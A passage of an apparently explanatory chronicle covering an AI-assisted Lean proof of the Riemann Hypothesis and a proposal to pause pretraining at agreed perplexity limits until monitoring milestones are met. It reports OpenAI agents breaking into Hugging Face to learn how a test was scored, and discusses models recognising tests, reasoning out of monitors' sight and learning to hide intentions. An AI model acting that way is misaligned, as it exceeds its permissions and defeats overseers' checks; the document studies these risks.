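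Sharma's worry is the stronger one when a company considers slowing down alone, because missed targets cost it money immediately and no law rewards it for restraint. Disclosure could matter more if the companies first agreed on a limit, but only if the limit were precise. A promise to develop AI at a responsible pace is too vague for a court to find that a company broke it. If a company falsely reported staying below an agreed score, however, investors could prove the report wrong.

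## 20 November: a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with AI

On Friday 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859, and it had become the most famous open question in mathematics. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, 2026) had surveyed 165 years of work on it nine months earlier. The result is about prime numbers and has no direct bearing on AI safety, but it alarmed people well outside mathematics because some who fear advanced AI had long seen solving this problem as a warning sign.

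### What the hypothesis has to do with prime numbers

A prime is a whole number above 1 that can't be divided evenly by anything except 1 and itself. The gaps between primes are irregular: 11 and 13 are only 2 apart, but there are no primes between 113 and 127. Over long stretches, though, primes thin out in an orderly way. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so near a million about one in 14 is prime. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. For a million, the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. The Riemann Hypothesis concerns how large this error can become.

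Riemann approached the question through the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Multiplying 1/(1 − 1/p^s) for every prime p gives the same function, because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. The function therefore contains complete information about the primes. The sum has a finite value only when s is large enough, but mathematicians can extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. A zero is a point where the extended function equals 0. Some zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are easy to find and understand. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2, which means they lie on one vertical line.

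Each of these other zeros contributes a wave to the count of primes, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows as x increases. A zero with real part 1/2 gives a wave that grows roughly like the square root of x, while a zero with real part 3/4 would give one that grows roughly like x to the power 3/4. Between a million and a trillion, the square root of x becomes 1,000 times larger, while x to the power 3/4 becomes about 32,000 times larger. Zeros off the line would come in pairs that mirror each other across it, so a zero to the left would have a partner to the right with a faster-growing wave. The primes are therefore as regular as they can be if every zero is on the line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) says that the hypothesis gives the best possible control over how far the count can stray.

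Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that this concerns primes sorted by their remainders when divided by a number such as 10. Every prime except 2 and 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and each ending gets about a quarter of the primes up to x. The generalized hypothesis means that the count for each ending differs from its estimate by only about the square root of x.

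### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Alpöge had been competing with OpenAI since the summer. In July he settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, with Claude Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). He was also working with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth could develop a point where its speed or pressure becomes infinite. This question, like the Riemann Hypothesis, was a Millennium Prize problem with a $1 million prize.

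On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the problem. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system of up to 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, that proved such points can occur. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Buckmaster had published a statement hours earlier saying that he and Alpöge had found an almost identical solution to one part of the problem, though they had no proof of the whole.

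The two had worked for most of a year on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered. Progress was slow until mid-August, when it became rapid with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster said that OpenAI began pressing him for a phone call on 3 September, and that he learned on Sunday 6 September that it was about to claim a result of its own. Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* that same day.

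Kahn reports that some mathematicians raised questions about cheating and intimidation. Williams later wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that OpenAI was criticized for allegedly bullying the pair. These remain allegations. Scientific American (2026) expected that working out how the two proofs differed would take time, and noted that the origins of an AI's mathematical ideas are notoriously hard to trace. If both groups built on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, their proofs could look alike without either having copied the other. Scientific American also reported that Buckmaster thought the power of the models was a far bigger story than his complaint, and hoped the companies would "set the petty posturing aside".

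They kept competing. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Williams counts 706 significant results, while Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts. One of them proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim that the zeros' real parts stay a fixed distance below 1 but need not all equal 1/2. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts managed to unpack that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

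A company in this position has another reason not to slow down alone, since its rival may be weeks from the same famous result. But the rivals also helped each other. Alpöge and Buckmaster used OpenAI's models, and the work on the Riemann Hypothesis began with an idea from OpenAI's October release.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The work took about six weeks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from OpenAI's release on 6 October to the generalized hypothesis on 16 November.

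The central idea comes from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov about function fields, where mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis. To limit the number of points of some kind, Stepanov constructed a function with a repeated zero at each one. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most 100 points. The repeats, called multiplicity, make the bound strong. In function fields, one can find them by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

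Alpöge says that he and Claude had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided them to the right comparable situation for the real problem. This led them to consider long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift imitating some of the missing multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a million if X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

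An illustrated guide, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), explains how the argument then rules out zeros off the line. The chains of lifts help show that certain sums over primes never rise much above the square root of x throughout very long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push the sums past this limit within those stretches, so there can't be one. Because the zeros come in mirrored pairs, there can't be one to the left either.

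Alpöge chose the problem, saw the connection with Stepanov and steered the early work. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admits he has not mastered some of the mathematics the proof uses. His account is the main evidence of who did what, and he had no obvious reason to understate his own part, except perhaps loyalty to his employer. Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have been close to a proof. He has a manuscript of more than 900 pages, written without AI, but Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

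The release came one day after Anthropic's stock market debut, which invited suspicion. Alpöge says that the proof came together late the previous Sunday night, that he asked Amodei whether he could announce it, and that there was a constraint. He does not say what it was, but the share sale is an obvious candidate, since American rules restrict what a company may say while it is selling stock. He calls the cynical view of the timing false. If Anthropic had wanted the proof to raise its offering price, it would have done better to release it a few days earlier.

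### How mathematicians checked 17 million lines

Claude's explanation of the proof in ordinary mathematical language was more than 250,000 pages long, so Alpöge published only the Lean version. That version had 17 million lines, which Williams said was probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written.

A proof in Lean consists of very small steps. A program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms or from something the kernel has already accepted. Nobody has to understand the proof's ideas to run the kernel. People do have to make sure that the proof reaches the right conclusion and that the kernel has no faults. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask of AI-written Lean proofs only nine days before the certification, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.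 The answers for Alpöge's proof were as follows:

1. **Is the statement correct?** Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained the hypothesis, thanks to a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe. Alpöge therefore could not word it to suit his proof.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
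3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers in different programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the theorem's two-line statement in Lean. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is a technicality, because the zeta function has no value there but Lean requires one. A number theorist can confirm in a minute that this is the Riemann Hypothesis, but could not check the 17 million lines of the proof by reading them.

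On 21 November the maintainers of Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof, declaring "full confidence" in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had also addressed the more remote possibility that Lean's own logic might have a flaw an AI could exploit. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, which assumes set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checks ran on an exported file, so malicious code in the original could not affect them.

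Sutherland found that one checker took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof and another took a little over three. Two older programs gave no verdict because they did not support one of the proof's constructions, but a newer version of one of them accepted the proof.

The certification covers the Riemann Hypothesis itself. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) confirmed the generalized version too. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, ran them through two kernels without errors, and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

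Alpöge had predicted that his argument would be "massively simplified". Five days later, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. They also made a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran the short edition through six kernels, and all six accepted it.

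Some mathematicians were unhappy with how the result arrived. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could yet understand the proof, take responsibility for it or be fully certain that it was correct. It called for democratic oversight of AI companies, whose power over science it considered a threat to society. About three hours after the group posted its statement, the certification resolved the doubt about correctness, but not the other complaints. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight to count as one.

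Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in the usual sense of "proved", but people are still working to understand the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI models from three companies, which still relies on thirteen assumptions that it does not prove. People could trust the result without following the reasoning because they could check the conclusion by machine. The delay matters for the debate about AI because they have no such check for most of what they want from AI, including good intentions.

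### Why the proof alarmed people who worry about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, responded soon after the announcement in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He called the Riemann Hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said that, over three decades, people had named it in advance more often than any other single challenge. Before the proof, he said, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons need 90 per cent, but the same production line might get there.

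A warning sign carries more weight if people choose it beforehand, because nobody can then pick whichever result looks most frightening, but it still has to be a sign of the right thing. Williams recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing material for the task. Bostrom's scenario is about an AI pursuing a harmless goal by catastrophic means. Since Claude reached the goal without such means, the proof is evidence of greater ability but hardly evidence that Bostrom's scenario is near.

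Yudkowsky also pointed out that one week earlier, forecasters on the site Metaculus had still expected a solution in 2035. As recently as July, their date had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz thinks the 2035 date overstates the surprise somewhat, because many forecasters don't keep their predictions up to date, but he agrees that almost nobody expected 2026. In August, when Claude made progress on a related problem about primes, Scientific American reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. When asked about a 40-day window, Claude put the chance of a proof at 0.05 per cent.

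Forecasters then seem to have erred in the other direction. Within about a week, a betting market's odds that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50, which Mowshowitz considered an overreaction. Both errors are reasons to distrust confident predictions about what AI will not be able to do next year, and they make it harder to plan a slowdown around an expected date.

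### Whether an AI that can do this can also improve AI

Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, and Lean can score any formal proof. A computer can also score some AI research, for instance by measuring whether a change makes a program run faster or helps a model predict text more accurately. So if training can make a model this good at number theory, it might make one equally good at designing its successor.

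The difficulty is that testing a new training method takes much longer than checking a proof. Sutherland's fastest checker went through the entire Riemann proof in three minutes. To test a training method, a company has to train a model with it, which can take weeks and many expensive chips. An AI that gets a result every five minutes can test 288 ideas in a day. If each result takes a week and there are only enough chips for one experiment at a time, it can test 52 in a year, however clever it is. The results are also less certain than a valid proof, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

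This objection is strong against the idea that AI research will soon move as fast as mathematics has, but AI research could still speed up a good deal. Some research tasks, such as speeding up the code that trains a model, take minutes to test. A researcher who can tell which ideas are promising also needs to run fewer experiments. The Riemann proof required this kind of judgement, because Lean can check a finished argument but not whether a half-formed strategy is worth another week. Claude made a good guess of this kind when it chose how long to make the chain of lifts, although Alpöge had already supplied much of the direction.

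OpenAI's record suggests that skill at mathematics and skill at AI research improve together. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that the company had not prioritized mathematical research because it was aiming at recursive self-improvement. Two days later, OpenAI announced that it had solved Navier–Stokes. If a company focused on AI research solves a Millennium problem almost as a by-product, skill at one probably brings a lot of skill at the other. But METR's measurements at Anthropic are more direct evidence about AI research than any theorem.

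Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would be reassuring about many dangers, but less so about the danger of AI speeding up AI research, which consists largely of mathematics and coding. Williams notes that the proof seems similar to the mathematical optimization that improves AI models, and concludes that nobody knows whether faster progress will follow.

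Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that AI will soon make similar leaps in AI research but denies that this makes a catastrophe more likely. He thinks it is lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act freely in the wider world. In his view, Claude has shown that people can leave it to work unsupervised for weeks, since it neither persuaded Alpöge to choose an easier problem nor broke into a university's computers to look for a solution. An AI that can work through 175,000 files of Lean might also work through the billions of features inside a neural network, which researchers would need to understand to know what a model is really aiming at.

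One project in which AI behaved well is limited evidence, especially since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July to learn how a test was scored. Snider's hope also depends on safety research being a problem that AI can solve. The commenter Random Developer replied that robust alignment may be far harder than the Riemann Hypothesis, or may not exist at all. In that case, an AI that can prove the hypothesis would be excellent at helping to build more powerful AI long before it made any lasting progress on controlling such systems.

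Yudkowsky's point about testing strengthens this reply. A company can measure automatically whether a new model is more capable, but nobody can state "this model will not deceive us" in Mathlib and have a kernel check the proof. If AI improves fastest at whatever a computer can score, it will tend to speed up capability work more than alignment work. Snider could answer that researchers can invent better tests for alignment, perhaps with AI's help. That would take time, and the commenter wanted companies to provide it by slowing capability work and putting massive resources into alignment instead.

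## 22 November: what Pachocki disclosed and proposed

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a test of text prediction, which are figures AI companies rarely share. He proposed that the industry use such scores to decide when to stop and wait. His proposal pairs this computed measure of capability with a milestone for monitoring that people would have to define and judge.

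### How to calculate perplexity

Perplexity is a statistical term here and, as KIberblick points out, has nothing to do with the AI search service of the same name. It measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, takes the natural logarithm and reverses the sign. The average of these values over all N tokens is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

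log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Raschka uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If a model gave the three words after "I" probabilities of 10, 50 and 5 per cent (invented figures), their negative log-probabilities would be 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00. The average of these, the log-perplexity, is 2.00, which gives a perplexity of about 7.4. On average, the model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing between 7.4 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

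Dividing 1 by the perplexity gives the typical probability of the correct token, which is about 14 per cent in this example. This is a geometric mean, so it is lower than the ordinary average of 22 per cent. It also falls sharply when the model gives a correct token a very low probability, so a model can't get a good score by predicting only the easy tokens well. If the model had given "chocolate" only 0.05 per cent, the ordinary average would still be 20 per cent, but the perplexity would rise from 7.4 to 34.

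### Why a good predictor is also a good compressor

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, which he says is equivalent to training a predictor. He cites Shannon's 1948 source coding theorem, which concerns how far a message can be compressed.

Suppose two computers have copies of the same language model, and one must send the other a text in as few bits as possible. Both can calculate the same predictions for the next token, so both can assign the same short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, and 10 bits for 1 in 1,024. The better the model predicts the text, the shorter the message is. The reverse also holds, because a compressor that uses shorter codes for some continuations is treating them as more likely, and anyone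 can convert its code lengths back into probabilities.

The average message length in bits per token is the log-perplexity divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693). A million tokens take up about 179,000 bytes at a log-perplexity of 0.99 and about 137,000 bytes at 0.76.

Compression is connected to intelligence because the best way to shorten a text is often to work out what produced it. A program that uses only the frequency of each digit has to treat a list of the first thousand square numbers as thousands of fairly random digits, while a program that has found the rule can shrink the list to almost nothing. Similarly, a model that has learned what a piece of software is for can predict the next line better than one that has learned only which words usually follow each other. Pachocki considers progress in compression "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI".

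### The scores

OpenAI measured 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), describes the test. Private code is a sensible choice because a model can't have memorised it from the public web, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. The scores are for base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet had any post-training.

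The first, second and last columns below follow the values and descriptions that KIberblick takes from the essay. The other columns come from the formulas above.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37 per cent | 1.43 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
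| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40 per cent | 1.31 | Usable chains of thought, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Current models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45 per cent | Below 1.15 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47 per cent | 1.10 | Major results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50 per cent | About 1 | Unknown |

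The increase from 37 to 47 per cent, from the first ChatGPT to a model that does original mathematics, has a large effect on longer passages because a passage's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a typical 20-token line of code, the model at 0.76 gives the correct line a probability about 100 times higher than GPT-3.5 does. For a 100-token passage, the ratio is about 10 billion.

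The average also doesn't show where the improvement happens. Much of any program is nearly certain, such as the bracket that closes an expression, and even an old model predicts it well. If half the tokens were this easy, and every model gave them a probability of 99 per cent, the typical probability for the other half would have risen from 14 per cent to 22 per cent. The improvement would then be concentrated in the tokens that are harder to work out.

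A log-perplexity of 0.693 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. This value lies inside the window from 0.68 to 0.70, but it has no special significance, because the same models would score differently on a different set of test code. Pachocki chose the window by extrapolating from recent progress. He expects transformative capabilities there, but he doesn't know which ones, and he thinks developers may not be testing for them today.

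His most striking evidence comes from the model at about 0.76. Soon after OpenAI switched to it, according to KIberblick, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single thread on Slack, the company's internal chat. On 6 October, OpenAI publicly released hundreds of mathematical results, which it attributed in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to an internal frontier model. It said that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Counting by problem, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that the model had made progress on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems. It solved 63 per cent of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27 per cent.

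OpenAI did not give that model's perplexity when it released the results. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) guesses from the labels on the November chart that the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. This would fit Pachocki's account. But the results also depended on post-training, so they can't show how much of the new ability came from better prediction alone.

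### A flat curve, then a steep fall

Mowshowitz notes that scores stayed flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, improved a great deal by GPT-6.2, and are better still for OpenAI's next internal model. The exception during the flat period was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5.

Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months. At the new rate it would take less than five months, which is the main reason the curve alarmed people.

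But the steep line covers less than a year, and gw has an explanation that does not require AI to be speeding up research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at the same time. If so, part of the fall was delayed progress arriving at once, and the fall may not continue at the same speed. One way to allow for this is to ignore the bend and use the average rate since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Log-perplexity has fallen by 0.15 since then, or about 0.04 a year, and at that rate the window is about a year and a half away. This seems a reasonable middle estimate, although it assumes that OpenAI has caught up and has no backlog of ideas left to use.

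The shape could also be partly an artefact of the test. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits it used little test data. The small sample matters less than it would in an opinion poll, because every model predicted the same text, so an unusually easy passage would help them all. A more specific worry is that newer models train more heavily on code, so they may have improved more at predicting code than anything else. Ivanov tested for this kind of effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 models that anyone can download. Their scores on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated, which makes the worry less serious, though none of the 19 is one of the OpenAI models on the chart.

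### The weaknesses Pachocki admits

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki himself raises. One is that companies' scores are hard to compare, because each company tests on its own data and divides text into tokens differently. The companies could probably solve this by testing their models on the same text and correcting for the differences in tokens.

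Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model can write malware or design a pathogen, which is the kind of thing a safety team wants to know. It is useful as a warning only if lower scores reliably bring new abilities, and even then the warning is vague. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki matched the abilities in the table to the scores after the fact, and for the next window he predicts only that something important will probably happen. Only four data points support that prediction, but a company can have a reason to examine a model carefully without knowing exactly what it will be able to do.

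A limit based on perplexity would miss everything that happens after pretraining, which is its most serious weakness. Learning to reason in writing makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as equals. Much of the difference in their capability came from reinforcement learning.

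Finally, nobody knows how low the score can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, such as the arbitrary name a programmer gives a variable, and Shannon's theorem implies that this uncertainty limits how well any model can do on average. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.20, but almost half if it were 0.60. Near the minimum, a tiny improvement in the score might therefore bring a very large improvement in ability, and equal steps between limits would not be equally safe.

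Pachocki prefers perplexity despite all this because developers solve a typical benchmark within a year or two and then have to replace it, while perplexity has stayed the same measure for years. Perplexity also falls whether a company uses more chips or better methods, so a company can't avoid a perplexity limit by training more efficiently, as it could with a limit on computing power. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says researchers can use perplexity to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so OpenAI and Anthropic both already treat the number as informative internally.

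### The proposal step by step

The proposal itself takes up a single paragraph of the essay, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. It asks for the following:

1. **A shared measure.** Companies would track general capability with a measure "rooted in perplexity", so that they could compare their models with each other's.
2. **Shared rules for testing.** Before anyone first uses a model in the window from 0.68 to 0.70, the companies would try to agree on how to evaluate such models and how open to be about the results. They would also agree on how to challenge each other's safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.
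3. **A first common limit.** Developers would commit not to go beyond a stated level, based on perplexity "and other measurements".
4. **A milestone for passing it.** The standard would specify what researchers must achieve before anyone continues. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.
5. **Further limits.** After the first milestone, the companies would set another limit and another condition, and so on.

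Lower perplexity means a more capable model, so a limit on capability is a minimum perplexity score. Suppose the companies agreed on a first limit of 0.70 on a shared test. A developer can test a model repeatedly during pretraining, so it would see the score fall to 0.74 and then 0.72, and would have to stop before the score went below 0.70. It could still post-train, study and sell the model, but it could not pretrain a stronger one until someone had shown that the new monitor worked. The companies might then set the next limit at 0.65 and require something more demanding. All these numbers are invented.

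A limit of this kind would take effect earlier than a rule about release, which would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Pachocki wants testing rules in place by the time a model is "first used", which includes internal use.

He also says the measure would work "regardless of the degree of automation" in AI development. Senator Hickenlooper's suggested ban on recursive self-improvement would require someone to decide how much of the research AI was allowed to do. A common limit would avoid this problem because it would apply to the resulting model, whether people or agents had found the better training method. But the companies could keep discovering better methods while they waited and use them all as soon as the limit rose.

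Pachocki connects the window from 0.68 to 0.70 with the rules for testing and does not say that it is the proposed limit. He wants those rules in place when developers first use models in that window, so he evidently expects developers to build some. The first limit could lie inside the window or below it, or the companies could decide to stop before reaching it.

### What he left open

Pachocki left open the number and date of the first limit, and which other measurements should count. Including a test of finished models would extend the limit to post-training. Without one, a company could obey the limit while making another improvement like the one from GPT-4o to o3.

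The example of a milestone is still too vague to apply. A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring might have to catch nine out of ten models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, or 99 out of 100, or it might have to work on models that know how it works. A company impatient to continue would have an interest in choosing the easiest requirement. Someone therefore has to judge whether the industry has reached the milestone, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say who would do this.

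He also did not explain how anyone would verify the scores. An outside evaluator would need a text that no company had seen, because a company could improve its score by training on the test or possibly worsen it on purpose. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily. The evaluator would also need access to each model's exact probabilities before release, which ordinary users don't get. Checking a known model's score is probably easier than making sure the company isn't training another model it hasn't mentioned, which would require the evaluator to see how the company uses its computers. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check the scores and look for undisclosed models.

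The proposal also includes no penalty for crossing the limit. Pachocki writes that developers would be "committed" to it without saying to whom, and Kaplan describes companies adopting the limits individually. This is weaker than an agreement that binds the companies to each other. In the example of companies A and B, A could adopt the limit and find that B had adopted a looser one or none at all. A would then pause alone, and the companies would lose the joint pause that made both better off.

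Some of this vagueness was deliberate. Davidmanheim reports that three OpenAI staff members, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied to critics that the company was not making a specific proposal. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he suggested working out the details through the safety standards that the companies had agreed to set under the White House Accord, and said that a discussion of perplexity could help. Leaving the number open is reasonable, since rivals are more likely to accept a limit they helped to choose. But a company can support common limits in principle without giving anything up, and no one can tell which companies would stop until someone names a figure.

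### Why Pachocki thought it was urgent

Pachocki's argument for acting soon begins with the Slack thread. If solutions to famous problems can start arriving one after another when a company switches to a slightly better model, something similar might happen in AI research. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a comparable burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI's help. Better training algorithms lower perplexity directly, so the first breakthroughs could produce the model that finds the next ones.

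The comparison with mathematics is suggestive but not very strong. It rests on one episode, and a burst in AI research would probably be slower because testing a new training method takes far longer than checking a proof. Still, the comparison gives a reason not to wait for clear signs of trouble. OpenAI's score had improved by only a few hundredths when the mathematical results began to arrive, so a company watching for a gradual increase in ability would have had little warning.

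Pachocki does not expect work on alignment and monitoring to keep up, according to KIberblick. He predicts that the main methods of checking alignment will get worse, and that models will become better at recognising when they are in training or in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave well there and differently elsewhere, so good results become less reassuring. He also cites an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

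This finding supports the link between pretraining and weaker monitoring that Pachocki drew in September. It is the best argument for limiting pretraining specifically, because one number then measures both the danger and the loss of oversight. It also makes the limit's failure to cover post-training somewhat less damaging. A company at the limit could still improve its models by training them to reason at greater length in writing, which monitors can at least read. However, reinforcement learning can teach models to game their tests and hide their intentions, so the company would be replacing one risk with another that is easier to monitor.

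The timetable is tight on almost any reading of the curve. If the 2026 rate continued, the industry would have less than five months from the model at 0.76 to agree on how to test models in the next window. At the slower average rate, it would have about a year and a half. Even the voluntary White House Accord took most of September to reach after Pachocki's and Amodei's first essays. Developing a working successor to chain-of-thought monitoring is a research problem, and nobody can say how long it will take.

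## Why the call came when it did

News outlets placed Pachocki's essay in different contexts. Kahn made the strongest claim, saying in *Fortune* on 24 November that Pachocki wrote it "at least partly in response to the Riemann Hypothesis news". He said a "quieter sense of panic" had gripped many AI researchers while boardroom and stock market stories filled the headlines, and gave METR's report on Anthropic as one key reason. The proof then added to the alarm, on the reasoning that an AI that can solve such a problem can probably also improve how companies design and train AI models.

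Bloomberg covered the proposal alongside the midterm elections and the prospect of new safety rules. Reuters reported rising concern, inside and outside the industry, about AI's rapidly growing capabilities, but mentioned none of the month's events. Stanciuc, in The Next Web, described "a nervous moment for the industry" and looked back to September, citing Altman's remarks at Dreamforce and Pachocki's earlier essay.

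The lawsuit and the stock offering hardly figured in explanations of the call's timing. Kahn mentioned the offering as a separate story. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), California's suit came up in *MIT Technology Review*'s later interview with Pachocki, but as background on the Hugging Face break-in.

These accounts do not contradict each other, since Bloomberg and Reuters described the setting and only Kahn named a cause. He cites no source for it in that sentence. Someone at OpenAI may have told him, or he may have inferred it from the dates. The dates would be poor evidence, because an essay published on almost any of those days would have closely followed something that could have prompted it. Eight such events took place between 3 and 20 November: the elections, METR's report, Anthropic's amended filing, the nonprofits' suit, California's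 suit, a new OpenAI model, Anthropic's debut and the Riemann proof. Of the 19 days from 4 to 22 November, 16 were either the day of one of these events or within two days after it.

### Five possible causes

All five of the events that reporters or readers might suspect came before the essay, though some left Pachocki very little time to react.

| Event | Days before the essay | How the press connected it | Closest point in Pachocki's own essays |
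|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm elections | 19 | Bloomberg gave them as context | Shared safety bars that governments might enforce (September) |
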